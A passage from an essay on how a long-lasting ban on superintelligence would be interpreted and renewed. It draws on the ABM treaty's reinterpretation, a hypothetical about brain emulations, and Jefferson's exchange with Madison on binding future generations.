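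Consulting stored copies of the drafters' minds helps less when the drafters disagreed with one another. The missile treaty is a good test because it was reinterpreted only 13 years after it was signed, when many of the negotiators were still alive. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, rejected the broad reading, but Paul Nitze, another member of the delegation, came to accept it. Nitze was by then advising the administration that wanted the broad reading, and a copy of his mind from 1972 would have had no such position to protect. But that copy might still have disagreed with Smith's, and the Soviet negotiators' copies might have disagreed with both. States often agree on a vague phrase because they can't agree on anything clearer, and in those cases there is no common intention to preserve.

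The hardest cases are those the drafters never thought about. Suppose a ban forbids AI beyond human control, and three centuries later somebody digitally emulates a human brain and runs a million copies at a thousand times normal speed. The drafters wanted humans to stay in charge, but they may have had no opinion on whether an emulation counts as a human or a machine.

An enforcer could ask stored copies of the drafters, but it would first have to explain the technology and probably much of the history in between. With too little explanation, they would be judging something they didn't understand, and with a full one they would form a new opinion, which might depend on who briefed them and in what order. Either way, they would be making a new decision. It might be wise, but it would have no more claim to be the ban's original meaning than a living court's decision based on the same records.

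Drafters can still make their intentions more useful by recording how they would decide several thousand invented cases, including their reasons and disagreements. They should also name a body to decide cases the record doesn't settle. Otherwise, an enforcer that assumes the drafters settled every case would make new law without realizing it.

### Leaving later generations free

Even if the founders' intentions could settle every case, later generations might reasonably object to being governed by them. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation may bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. He wanted renewal to be an active choice because factions, bribery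 and inertia could prevent the repeal of a bad law.

Madison replied that some acts of one generation benefit the next, which may therefore owe something in return. He also feared that laws with an expiry date would cause a struggle each time they lapsed. This second objection is especially strong for a ban on superintelligence. If the ban lapsed for one month while legislators argued about renewing it, a company that was ready to train a superintelligence might have enough time to do so.

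Jefferson's principle can also support a ban. If one generation lets a technology kill everyone, nobody is left to exercise the freedom he wanted to protect. Later generations can lift a ban, but they can't choose to be without an uncontrollable superintelligence. The same reasoning, however, counts against an enforcer that nobody can remove. Its founders might have been wrong about the danger, or right only until somebody learned to build such systems safely. Scher and colleagues intend their halt to last only until that happens, potentially for decades, although their agreement has no expiry date.

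One option is to let people lift the central prohibition only through two votes held 19 years apart. This would prevent any government from ending it in a panic or for a temporary advantage, while still leaving people a way to end it. Replacing a faulty enforcer would have to be much quicker, because people might not survive 19 years under a dangerous one, and the ban could remain in force during the change.
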